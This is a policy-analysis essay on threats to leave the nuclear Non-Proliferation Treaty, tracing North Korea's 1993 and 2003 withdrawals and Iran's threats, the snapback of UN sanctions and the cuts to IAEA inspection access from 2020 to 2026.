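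The talks began in New York on 2 June, ten days before the notice would expire. In *VOA Note #13*, Quinones describes how Kang Sok-ju, the North Korean negotiator, let time run down and created a crisis at the last minute, hoping the other side would give more. This became his usual method, but it failed on 10 June, when Gallucci repeated the American position all day and said he had no authority to change it. By evening Kang had won nothing beyond the morning's offer of a joint statement, a pledge not to threaten force, and a promise of no nuclear first strike as long as North Korea stayed in the NPT.

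On 11 June the deadline put more pressure on the Americans. They had been insisting that North Korea agree to remain in the treaty, and they feared that other members would also leave if it did. After many hours, Gallucci settled for a suspension of its withdrawal notice.

### What each side gave

The *Joint Statement* (1993) takes up less than a page. The two governments agreed to three principles:

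- assurances that rule out using or threatening force, whether nuclear or conventional
- a secure and peaceful Korea without nuclear weapons, which meant full safeguards, impartially applied, and two governments that respected each other's sovereignty and stayed out of each other's domestic affairs
- backing for Korean reunification by peaceful means

They also agreed to continue their talks "on an equal and unprejudiced basis". North Korea "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" its withdrawal from the NPT.

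The United States gave North Korea general assurances and agreed to more talks, but provided no fuel, money or reactors. According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's NPT Withdrawal Declaration Triggers US-South Korea 'Emergency'*, a report on the South Korean files, North Korea had asked for the wording on reunification and non-interference. In return, North Korea postponed its withdrawal, but it did not promise to open the two waste sites or to stay in the treaty for any set period.

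Quinones remembers North Korea promising to "maintain" full safeguards, but the published text mentions safeguards only as a shared principle and requires them to be "impartial". North Korea's withdrawal notice had accused the inspectors of bias, so it could still argue that they had not yet met this condition.

After the press conference, with only Quinones and an interpreter present, Gallucci privately promised Kang to stop using the term "special inspections". In his note, Quinones describes such an inspection as one that the Security Council authorises and that a state cannot prevent by objecting. Both claims are wrong. The IAEA explains that the procedure was part of North Korea's safeguards agreement and that the agency's Director General invoked it. North Korea had already blocked the inspection by refusing it.

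Gallucci could not give away the IAEA's right to request inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), he also testified that the United States would support IAEA demands to inspect secret nuclear programmes. But the promise to Kang made it harder for American negotiators to press for the one special inspection that the agency had requested.

### Membership with almost no inspection

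Over the following year, North Korea's membership of the treaty proved to be of little value without full inspections. North Korea let IAEA staff maintain their cameras and seals, which it said was enough for the "continuity of safeguards", but would not allow full inspections. In December 1993 Blix reported that this access no longer gave any meaningful assurance that even the declared plants were being used peacefully. The inspectors left in March 1994.

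In May North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor. It had told the IAEA that this was the reactor's first load. The agency wanted to check, because an earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium. The operators removed the fuel in a way that made the check impossible, so inspectors lost some of the best evidence about North Korea's past activities while the country was still a member of the treaty.

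On 10 June 1994 the IAEA's Board concluded that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The agency maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding, because it depended on membership of the NPT, not of the IAEA. North Korea answered that it was in a special position and no longer had to let inspectors do their work. This claim was easier to make because North Korea had neither completed nor cancelled its withdrawal from the NPT. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, later called the claimed status "legally untenable".

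### Oil and reactors in return for a freeze

The United States now sought UN sanctions and seriously considered military action. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June 1994 defused the crisis, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

North Korea agreed to freeze five facilities: the 5-megawatt reactor, the plant where it separated plutonium, a fuel fabrication plant, and two larger reactors that it was still building. IAEA staff then stayed at Yongbyon continuously to verify the freeze. In return for the freeze, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the United States promised light-water reactors totalling 2,000 megawatts by 2003. Light-water reactors are less suited to making plutonium for weapons. North Korea would also receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was ready.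 North Korea itself had raised the idea of new reactors in July 1993. Gallucci called it an unexpected curveball but also saw some progress towards non-proliferation in it.

The crisis had started with a dispute over a special inspection of the waste sites. The agreement postponed that inspection, along with the dismantling of the frozen plants, for at least five years. But North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it could receive the key nuclear components of the first reactor, which gave it a reason to allow inspections eventually.

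That incentive never took effect. Workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002, and the key components were not due until mid-2005. The IAEA calculated in September 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's initial report. To finish by mid-2005, it would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea would not discuss a programme of work, and 17 rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the key issues.

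### Out with one day's notice

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium, a different route to a bomb. North Korea later denied having admitted this. The consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras on the 22nd, and ordered the inspectors out on the 27th. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

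North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. The joint statement gives this some support, because the United States had agreed to a text that described North Korea's suspension of its withdrawal as unilateral and open-ended. But North Korea owed notice to every other party and to the Security Council, and it could not agree with the United States alone to shorten the notice it owed the others.

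North Korea's reasons for leaving had also changed. Bunn and Timerbaev describe it as reinstating its 1993 notice, which had cited a military exercise and alleged that inspectors were biased. Du Preez and Potter (2003) report in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that its 2003 letter blamed President Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes. Since a notice must state the events behind it, the change suggests that the 2003 letter was a new notice, which required a full three-month waiting period.

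According to du Preez and Potter, the generally held view is that North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003, three months after 10 January. But VOA, the American broadcaster, reported in April that Japan considered North Korea still bound by the treaty because it had not followed the proper procedure.

Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argues that the failure to give proper notice would not necessarily keep North Korea in the treaty, or even delay its exit until April, because Article X words the three months' notice as a promise and not as a condition for leaving. Breaking the promise might entitle a state that suffered harm to some reparation. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, list three months' notice among four conditions for leaving lawfully, but conclude that the consequences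 of ignoring the conditions are uncertain and presumably up to the Security Council.

The date on which North Korea left the treaty affected which acts the IAEA's Board could condemn. On 12 February 2003 the Board voted by 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report North Korea to the Security Council for further non-compliance. If North Korea had left the treaty on 11 January, its safeguards agreement had lapsed a month before the vote, and the Board could condemn only what it had done earlier, such as expelling the inspectors. If it left in April, its continuing refusal to readmit them was also a violation.

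The Security Council did not settle the question. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records that the Council passed the IAEA's report to experts in February. One diplomat explained, "we've never seen a ball like this before". On 9 April, the day before the later date, members met and expressed concern, but China and Russia had blocked a formal statement.

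The withdrawal clause requires three months' notice, so it most naturally puts North Korea's exit in April, but governments had reasons not to choose a date. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) explains that if they recognised the exit, they would have to either tolerate it or penalise the use of a right that the treaty grants. They would also be admitting that a state can develop the basis for nuclear weapons as a member and then leave. Not recognising the exit would also make things easier if North Korea ever returned. But the ambiguity let North Korea use a return to the NPT as another bargaining chip.

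North Korea thus left after breaking the treaty and, as Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, observes, suffered no negative consequences for withdrawing.

### What the freeze was worth

Supporters of the Agreed Framework can point to eight years, from late 1994 to December 2002, in which inspectors confirmed that the plants at Yongbyon made no plutonium. How much North Korea would otherwise have made can only be estimated. Peh and Park cite a calculation that the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If it had started up in 1997 and run at that rate until the end of 2002, it would have produced 240 to 300 kilograms, enough for 30 to 60 warheads. Gallucci's estimate of more than 100 warheads presumably also includes plutonium from the 200-megawatt reactor.

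The start date is a guess, and a country in severe economic crisis might have finished the reactor late or not at all. But even a tenth of the projected output would have been enough for three to six warheads, while the undeclared plutonium at the centre of the 1993 dispute was enough for perhaps one or two. On plutonium alone, Washington was right to put future production ahead of past production.

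The concessions included oil, and under the agreed schedule North Korea was due about 3.5 million tons by the end of 2002. It never received a working reactor.

Critics have a stronger argument that the agreement postponed the removal of the roughly 8,000 fuel rods North Korea had unloaded in 1994, so the rods were still in the country when the freeze ended. North Korea undid the eight-year freeze in about two weeks, and once the inspectors had gone, it could turn the rods into plutonium for weapons within months. It said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and it tested one in October 2006 and another in May 2009. The rods would have been much less useful to North Korea if the agreement had required it to ship them abroad early on, though it might have refused to sign such a deal.

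The freeze also limited what inspectors saw. Peh and Park argue that the NPT worked in North Korea because inspectors detected violations and gave other governments credible evidence to act on. That is a fair account of 1992 and 1993, and North Korea's threat to leave did not make the Board withdraw its finding. It fits the uranium programme less well, because American intelligence had been gathering evidence of that programme since 1998, while the inspectors at Yongbyon were monitoring five unrelated plants.

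Comparing 1993 with 2002 does not settle the argument either. In 1993 the United States negotiated and North Korea stayed in the treaty. In late 2002 oil shipments stopped, Washington declined to "dole out 'rewards'" for compliance, and North Korea left within weeks and later tested a bomb. The contrast looks like evidence for accommodation, but North Korea also had less to lose by leaving in 2002, because by then it had the fuel rods, possibly a weapon or two and another route to a bomb. Critics of the earlier deal can reply that this stronger position came partly from the deal itself, which had allowed North Korea to keep the rods and hide its past nuclear activity.

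### What would decide the question

The value of the concessions depends on whether North Korea would have left the treaty in June 1993 if Gallucci had conceded nothing. Kang failed to get more on 10 June, and a North Korean diplomat proposed the suspension, which suggests that the government preferred not to leave. The Nautilus Institute's *Dynamics of Non Proliferation in Korea*, based partly on a visit that May, judged that the leadership had not yet decided whether to build a deployable weapon or trade most of the programme for better relations. If the threat was a bluff, the United States could have insisted on a commitment to stay, and North Korea would have had no suspended notice to revive in 2003, though it could still have given a new one.

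The value of the Agreed Framework depends on what would have happened in 1994 without a deal. Critics need to show that sanctions or force would have stopped the reactors without unacceptable harm. Effective sanctions required China's cooperation, and the year before, China had refused even to rule out a veto. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, official assessments found that any military action would have been hard to contain and would have caused immense casualties. Chinese records showing that Beijing was ready to let sanctions through in June 1994 would considerably strengthen the case for holding firm. Without such evidence, the likely alternative to the freeze is that North Korea would have kept producing plutonium, inside or outside the treaty.

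What the concessions bought also depends on when and why North Korea decided to enrich uranium. If it did so soon after signing the Agreed Framework, while the oil was arriving, it probably never intended to give up nuclear weapons, and the deal could only have delayed them. If it decided later, as insurance because the promised reactors were years behind schedule, delivering them sooner might have persuaded it to keep to the deal. The intelligence from 1998 predates the Bush administration, so that administration's coolness towards the deal cannot have been the original cause. But construction was already late by 1998, so both explanations remain possible.

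The plutonium freeze might have survived if oil deliveries had continued in late 2002 while the United States and North Korea negotiated over uranium. Alexander Losyukov, a Russian deputy foreign minister who visited Pyongyang in January 2003, said that North Korea was prepared, under certain conditions, to admit inspectors in return for American security guarantees. In 2007, after its first nuclear test, North Korea shut its plants at Yongbyon again and began to dismantle them under IAEA verification, in exchange for oil and the release of frozen funds. It restarted them in 2009, after a dispute over whether it had declared all its nuclear material. North Korea was evidently still willing to halt production in return for concessions, but it had not yet shown that it would fully disclose its past nuclear activities.

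## What followed when the threat was ignored? Iran, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 Iran warned the E3 that it would leave the NPT if they took its nuclear case to the Security Council. The E3 waited more than five years before doing so. Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026, after UN sanctions had returned and the IAEA had reported it to the Council. Israel and the United States also bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, which makes it hard to tell what effect the diplomatic pressure had by itself.

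### The threat of January 2020

On 5 January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer limit the number of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This was its fifth breach of the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had left in 2018. On 14 January the E3 opened the deal's dispute procedure, a series of meetings with deadlines that could end at the Security Council with the return of UN sanctions. Six days later Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, made his threat.

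IRNA's *Zarif* (2020), a report by Iran's state news agency, begins with Zarif saying that Iran will leave the NPT if the case goes to the Council. It later gives a softer version of the threat, in which a referral "may be followed by" a decision to leave, as President Hassan Rouhani had told the deal's other parties in a letter of May 2018. Zarif added that Iran would reverse its breaches if the Europeans kept their side of the deal.

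The E3 did not take the case to the Council. On 24 January Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, extended the first round of talks beyond its 15-day limit. In Tehran on 4 February, he said the three governments had agreed on "continuously postponing" the deadlines. Davenport (2020), in *Europe Seeks to Avoid UN Iran Sanctions*, wrote that a referral would probably destroy the deal, because Iran had threatened to leave both it and the NPT.

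### How much the threat explains

The E3 had decided to go slowly before Zarif spoke. In *What Europe's Dispute about Iran's Nuclear Program Means*, published on 15 January, Blanc (2020) noted that the E3 had made clear they would not rush. When they opened the procedure, they said they were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure" and warned against adding a proliferation crisis to the tension in the region. They may have had Rouhani's 2018 letter in mind, but none of the European statements that Davenport and Blanc quote gives the threat to leave the NPT as a reason for delay.

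The E3 had several other reasons not to refer the case to the Security Council. Curtis and Lincy point out in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* (2020) that once the case reached the Council, the United States could have forced the return of all UN sanctions. The E3 were also somewhat tolerant of Iranian breaches that followed the American withdrawal. Blanc thought they wanted to preserve a shell of the deal until Washington and Tehran were more ready to negotiate. Davenport suggested that they might be waiting for the American election in November, since the Democratic candidates all intended to rejoin the deal.

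Snapback would also have gained the E3 little. According to Blanc, American sanctions had already made most of the UN's economic measures largely symbolic, although the UN's limits on arms sales still mattered to Iran. An Iranian exit, meanwhile, would have ended the access that inspectors had under the Additional Protocol. Iran was still applying the Protocol in February 2020, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that this would always give prompt warning of any worrying development.

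Curtis and Lincy expected the E3 to reconsider if Iran reduced its cooperation with inspectors. Iran did so from 2021 and went on to enrich uranium to about 60 per cent, yet the E3 held back. Talks on restoring the deal gave them a reason to wait in 2021 and 2022. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the IAEA's Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate, none of which reported it to the Council. Governments stopping just short of the step Zarif had named would be expected to act this way, but the Board may instead have expected Russia and China to block any action by the Council.

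Snapback was designed to get around vetoes, so the vetoes cannot explain why the E3 left it unused. The changes that had taken place by August 2025 are a better clue. The power to use snapback would expire in October, almost nothing was left of the deal to save, inspectors had lost most of their access, and Washington and the E3 no longer disagreed about restoring the sanctions. Iran was still threatening to leave, so if that threat had been the main thing holding the E3 back, they would probably have kept waiting. The threat seems more likely to have reinforced a caution that had other causes.

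### The finding, the strikes and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran had failed for years to explain uranium particles found at places it had never declared. The agency linked the particles to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. According to UN Geneva (2025), Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and higher production. The Board delayed reporting the finding to the Security Council.

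The resolutions show that the Board made this finding in 2025, although accounts differ on the date. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures constitute non-compliance. In the resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), it only "recalls" this and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance in the 12 months since. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places the finding in June 2026, while bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years.

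Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board made its finding, and the United States soon joined in. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, later argued that the attacks had caused the supposed violations. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not visit the bombed plants, but they cannot explain the earlier finding.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes but did not leave the NPT. That summer the E3 offered to postpone the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iranian officials again said Iran might leave the NPT if UN sanctions returned. On 28 August the E3 started snapback anyway. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month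 delay failed a week later. The sanctions came back into force on 27 September, New York time.

The E3 had now done what Zarif had warned them against. But just before the sanctions returned, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran did not intend to leave the NPT. Instead, Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and rejected the sanctions as unlawful. In November the Board passed another resolution urging Iran to apply safeguards in full. Iran then cancelled an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

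Iran stayed in the treaty, as supporters of holding firm had predicted. But its cooperation with inspectors got worse, as Grajewski had feared, and a new war began five months later. Snapback cannot explain all of this, because Israel and the United States had attacked Iran, and Iran had suspended cooperation, before the E3 used it.

Snapback also did not test how Iran would behave under fully enforced UN sanctions. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the committee responsible for them as paralysed a year later. Iran may have stayed in the treaty partly because the restored sanctions added little to the American sanctions already in place.

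### War and referral in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 18 June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum on ending the war, with 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. On 8 July Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's security committee, said that if the United States attacked again, Iran's options would include leaving the NPT and changing its nuclear doctrine (Xinhua, *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if US attacks*, 2026).

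That same day President Trump declared the ceasefire over and American strikes resumed, according to *伊朗尚未决定退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Iran hit back at American bases in the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, but again stayed in the treaty.

Throughout this period, the IAEA's Board kept putting off its report to the Security Council. A joint statement by the E3 and the United States, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five Board meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 that ended without a report, and says that members wanted to give Iran time to choose a different path. The delay was a kind of accommodation, but it did not bring the inspectors back. After the June meeting, Iran barred them from every nuclear facility throughout the next reporting period.

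On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, suggested that inspections were impossible in any case while the war continued. The United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week, so his argument was reasonable for visits to bombed plants. It is a weaker excuse for Iran's failure to send the agency an updated account of its nuclear material, which Iran could have done without letting anyone in.

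Iran had warned two days before the vote that it would retaliate, but it first responded by condemning the resolution without mentioning retaliation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. On 24 September Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Legislators had meanwhile proposed leaving the NPT, but the government did not adopt the proposal.

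The referral gave Iran little to retaliate against. It imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any that followed. Both had joined Iran in saying that the referral had no legal basis. In October, Grossi was still asking for immediate access, this time at a Security Council meeting, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

On 23 November Baghaei said that no decision to leave had reached the foreign ministry and that Iran remained a party to the NPT, according to Vesti.az's *Багаи*. Iran had therefore not given formal notice. By then, two of the conditions Iranian officials had set for leaving had been met, and they had named another.

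| Condition for leaving the NPT | What happened | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| The case goes to the Security Council (January 2020) | The E3 started snapback in August 2025, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran in September 2026 | Recalled ambassadors in 2025 and offered conditional verification in 2026 |
| The United States attacks again (July 2026) | American strikes resumed on 8 July | Struck American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz |
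| Hostilities resume (November 2026) | Still hypothetical when Iran last commented | Had taken no decision by 23 November |

### How military force changed the threat

If Iran had left the treaty in 2020, the other members would have lost a working inspection system. By September 2026 they had already lost that system, so they risked less by ignoring Iran's threat to leave. In the bargaining model, their loss from an exit, *C*, had fallen, which strengthened the case for not giving in.

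But an exit could still do them a lot of harm. The IAEA estimated that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. It believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check. If Iran left, the other members would have a much weaker legal basis for demanding to see this material.

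The strikes also gave Iran a better legal argument for leaving. The bombing of safeguarded nuclear plants fits the "extraordinary events" of Article X much better than the military exercise that North Korea cited in 1993. Many governments would still doubt Iran's motives, though, because of the Board's earlier finding.

The use of force also changed the purpose of the threat. In 2020 Zarif was trying to prevent a referral. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, was saying Iran could leave if hostilities resumed. The IAEA cannot give him what he wants by easing its inspections, because only the United States and Israel can decide not to attack. The usual choice between accommodating Iran and holding firm therefore no longer covers the whole dispute.

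### Was the threat a bluff?

The simplest explanation for why Iran stayed is that it never meant to leave. Its officials named actions that would make it withdraw, other governments took them, and Iran remained a member. Pezeshkian disowned the threat in September 2025, when it should have been most useful.

But Iran did not accept full inspection either, which is what a bluffing state does in the inspection game. Its behaviour shows that it preferred obstructing inspectors to leaving the treaty, but not what it would do if obstruction did it as much harm as leaving.

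The people making the threats also changed. Zarif left his post as foreign minister in 2021, and a different government faced snapback in 2025. Ebrahim Rezaei, who made the July 2026 threat, was a legislator listing options. So the record could include both a real threat in 2020 that a later government chose not to carry out and some careless remarks that nobody in authority had approved.

### Is it worth more unused?

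Iran may also be threatening to withdraw rather than withdrawing because it can repeat the threat but carry it out only once. This would explain why Iran kept changing the condition for withdrawal but left the decision open. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei told Al Jazeera that Iran still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future", according to Xinhua. That reassures other governments about Iran's current policy but leaves them worried that it could change.

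In October a journalist asked Baghaei whether the foreign ministry meant to use parliament's proposal as leverage against the IAEA. Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026) reports that he called the debate very serious and said that Iran was a member "for now". His answer fits either explanation, because admitting that the proposal was leverage would almost certainly have weakened it.

Iran has gained little from the threat since 2025. It did not stop snapback or the referral, and governments that have twice seen Iran stay in the treaty are less likely to believe it next time. But Iran loses very little by repeating the threat, so even a small chance of influencing Washington might make it worthwhile.

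Continued membership also helps Iran to keep Russian and Chinese support. Мельникова (2026), in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, an article for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that neither country supported an Iranian exit, and she did not expect one soon. Iran needs their vetoes, and it can more easily ask them to defend it while it is in the treaty and says its programme is peaceful. Baghaei said in November that Iran consults Moscow and Beijing but decides such matters for itself, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The risk of losing two vetoes could still influence Iran's decision.

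### Would leaving invite attack?

Iran must give three months' notice before it can lawfully leave the treaty. That notice would alert its enemies that it might be about to build a bomb, and Israel or the United States might attack before the three months were up. In September 2026, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), the Iranian legislator Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's security committee, said that Iran would stay in the treaty on the instructions of higher officials. He added that merely announcing or debating an exit could bring further harm, and that Iran should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon.

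The legislator's argument fits both Iran's restraint and its refusal to rule out leaving the treaty, though one legislator's account of what higher officials want does not prove government policy. If Iran's leaders share his view, they do not intend to withdraw now but might do so if Iran secretly built a weapon. Other governments would then be badly mistaken to treat years of unfulfilled threats as a sign that Iran will always stay.

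Supporters of withdrawal object that membership did not protect Iran, which has been at war while still a member. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, linked attacks on nuclear sites to growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader. If fear of attack were the only thing keeping Iran in the treaty, one might have expected it to leave when American strikes resumed in July.

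But a government already under attack may still want to avoid giving its enemies another reason to escalate. In mid-November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Iran would put that respite at risk by giving notice of withdrawal.

The bluff explanation fits the evidence worst of the three because it doesn't explain why Iran kept resisting inspections. Fear of attack and the value of an unused threat fit better. They also support each other, because a government that expects leaving to be dangerous has good reason to get what it can from threatening to leave instead. It would count against both explanations if Iran gave notice of withdrawal during a lull in the fighting, or if records showed that its leaders had decided never to leave,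 whatever other governments did.

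## Restricting inspectors without leaving the treaty

Privacy is much of what a suspected state would gain by leaving a treaty, and it can get much of that privacy while remaining a member by gradually cutting inspectors' access. Iran has stayed in the NPT, but by late 2026 inspectors could enter only one of its nuclear plants.

### Why cut access in steps

A state that switches off an inspection camera but stays in the NPT can offer to switch it back on within a week in return for concessions. It can also still bargain with its membership, which it would give up by leaving. Meanwhile it keeps its seat at conferences, the protection of friendly governments and its access to nuclear trade. Iran's power station at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium, which the NPT allows Russia to supply only under safeguards. Bushehr is also the plant that inspectors can still visit, which suggests that Iran kept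 access open where closing it would have done Iran the most harm.

When a state restricts inspections gradually, no single cut clearly calls for a response. In the inspection game, suppose the accused state lowers the level of inspection from 1 to 0.2 in four equal cuts. The other members lose 0.2 from each cut, but they would lose 0.3 from a confrontation, which would reverse only the latest cut. They therefore let every cut pass and lose 0.8 in total. They might have done better to confront the state over the first cut and make clear that they would resist any others, but they could not have known then that others would follow.

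Some restrictions on inspectors are also lawful, so the other treaty members have no violation to cite. Several of Iran's restrictions were lawful, but the IAEA says Iran had no right to impose others.

### Iran's cuts, 2021 to 2026

On 15 February 2021, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would stop eight "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February (IAEA, 2021). One was the Additional Protocol, which Iran had signed in 2003 but never ratified. Another was modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The older rule normally required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA regards modified Code 3.1 as a legal obligation that Iran had no right to drop, but by listing it as a voluntary measure, Iran presented the breach as an end to voluntary cooperation.

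Inspectors kept their routine access to declared nuclear material. But the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists what they lost in February 2021, including daily access on request to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and checks on the production of centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. They also could no longer use the Additional Protocol to visit undeclared places.

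Iran left many cameras running but kept the recordings. According to Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*, Iran's envoy said the country would give the recordings to the IAEA if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would delete them otherwise.

In June 2022 the IAEA's Board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of undeclared uranium. Around the same time Iran disconnected 27 monitoring cameras, the Arms Control Association reported. The cameras had covered centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites, according to The Iran Primer's *Part 3*, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that Iran could now make new centrifuges and move them to unknown places. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that he gave Iran three to four weeks to restore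 the monitoring before the damage became a "fatal blow" to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran did not restore the monitoring in that time.

Iran barred several inspectors in September 2023. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that this removed about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country, who had unusual knowledge of enrichment. He condemned the step as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The IAEA Board took no action at its next meeting in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

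The largest loss of inspection access came in the summer of 2025, and Iran did not cause all of it. When Israel began bombing on 13 June, the IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran then suspended cooperation under a law of 2 July and stopped sending accounts of its nuclear material. In August it proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged plants case by case, and that the two sides negotiate access to damaged plants after Iran had reported on them. The IAEA insisted on its existing right to inspect.

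Iran partly reversed course that September, when it agreed procedures with Grossi in Cairo. In November Grossi said inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants (IAEA (2025)). They had seen none of the seven damaged plants that had held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the Board's resolution that day. The IAEA stopped its inspections again when the new war began in February 2026. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr, and the bombed plants were still closed to it in November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

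### Why a gap in the record is hard to fill

The IAEA lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material and important equipment are and how they got there. Inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact on their next visit and the footage has no breaks, they can assume that the cylinder still holds what they measured. For a whole plant, they add what it has produced to the opening stock, subtract what has left and check that the result matches what they find.

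If there is a gap in the monitoring record, inspectors no longer know what they should find. Suppose a workshop had made 1,000 centrifuge rotors when its cameras stopped recording. Inspectors return two years later and count 1,500, which matches the workshop's books. The books may be accurate, but the workshop could also have made 2,000 in total and sent 500 to an undeclared tunnel. Inspectors would have to search the whole country to rule that out.

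Inspectors with restricted access can use saved recordings, purchase records for raw materials and interviews with staff to narrow down what a state may have done. Most of this evidence comes from the state under suspicion, though, and some of it can be forged or destroyed.

In September 2025 the IAEA wrote that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, or of Iran's heavy water and ore concentrate. It did not say this about enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure again and compare with the last reliable figure. Bombing makes even that comparison difficult. If inspectors found 400 kilograms of Iran's most enriched uranium, and Iran said that the other 41 kilograms lay under rubble, the missing amount would be almost enough for a weapon.

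Iran can therefore only partly reverse its cuts to inspections. A government can readmit inspectors in a day, but even a willing one cannot recover the years of monitoring they missed.

### What inspectors last saw

The IAEA thinks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the rest is an estimate, according to Grossi's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The IAEA says it cannot give the current size, composition or location of the stock, although journalists often write that Iran "has" 440.9 kilograms.

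| Subject | Last checked by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Continuous monitoring of enrichment levels | June 2022 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Enrichment plant, Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| New enrichment plant, Isfahan | Never |

Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, because a state could quickly turn it into bomb material. By mid-November 2026 they had missed 17 months of checks. Before the strikes, Fordow alone was producing more than 34 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium a month, enough for one weapon in about six weeks.

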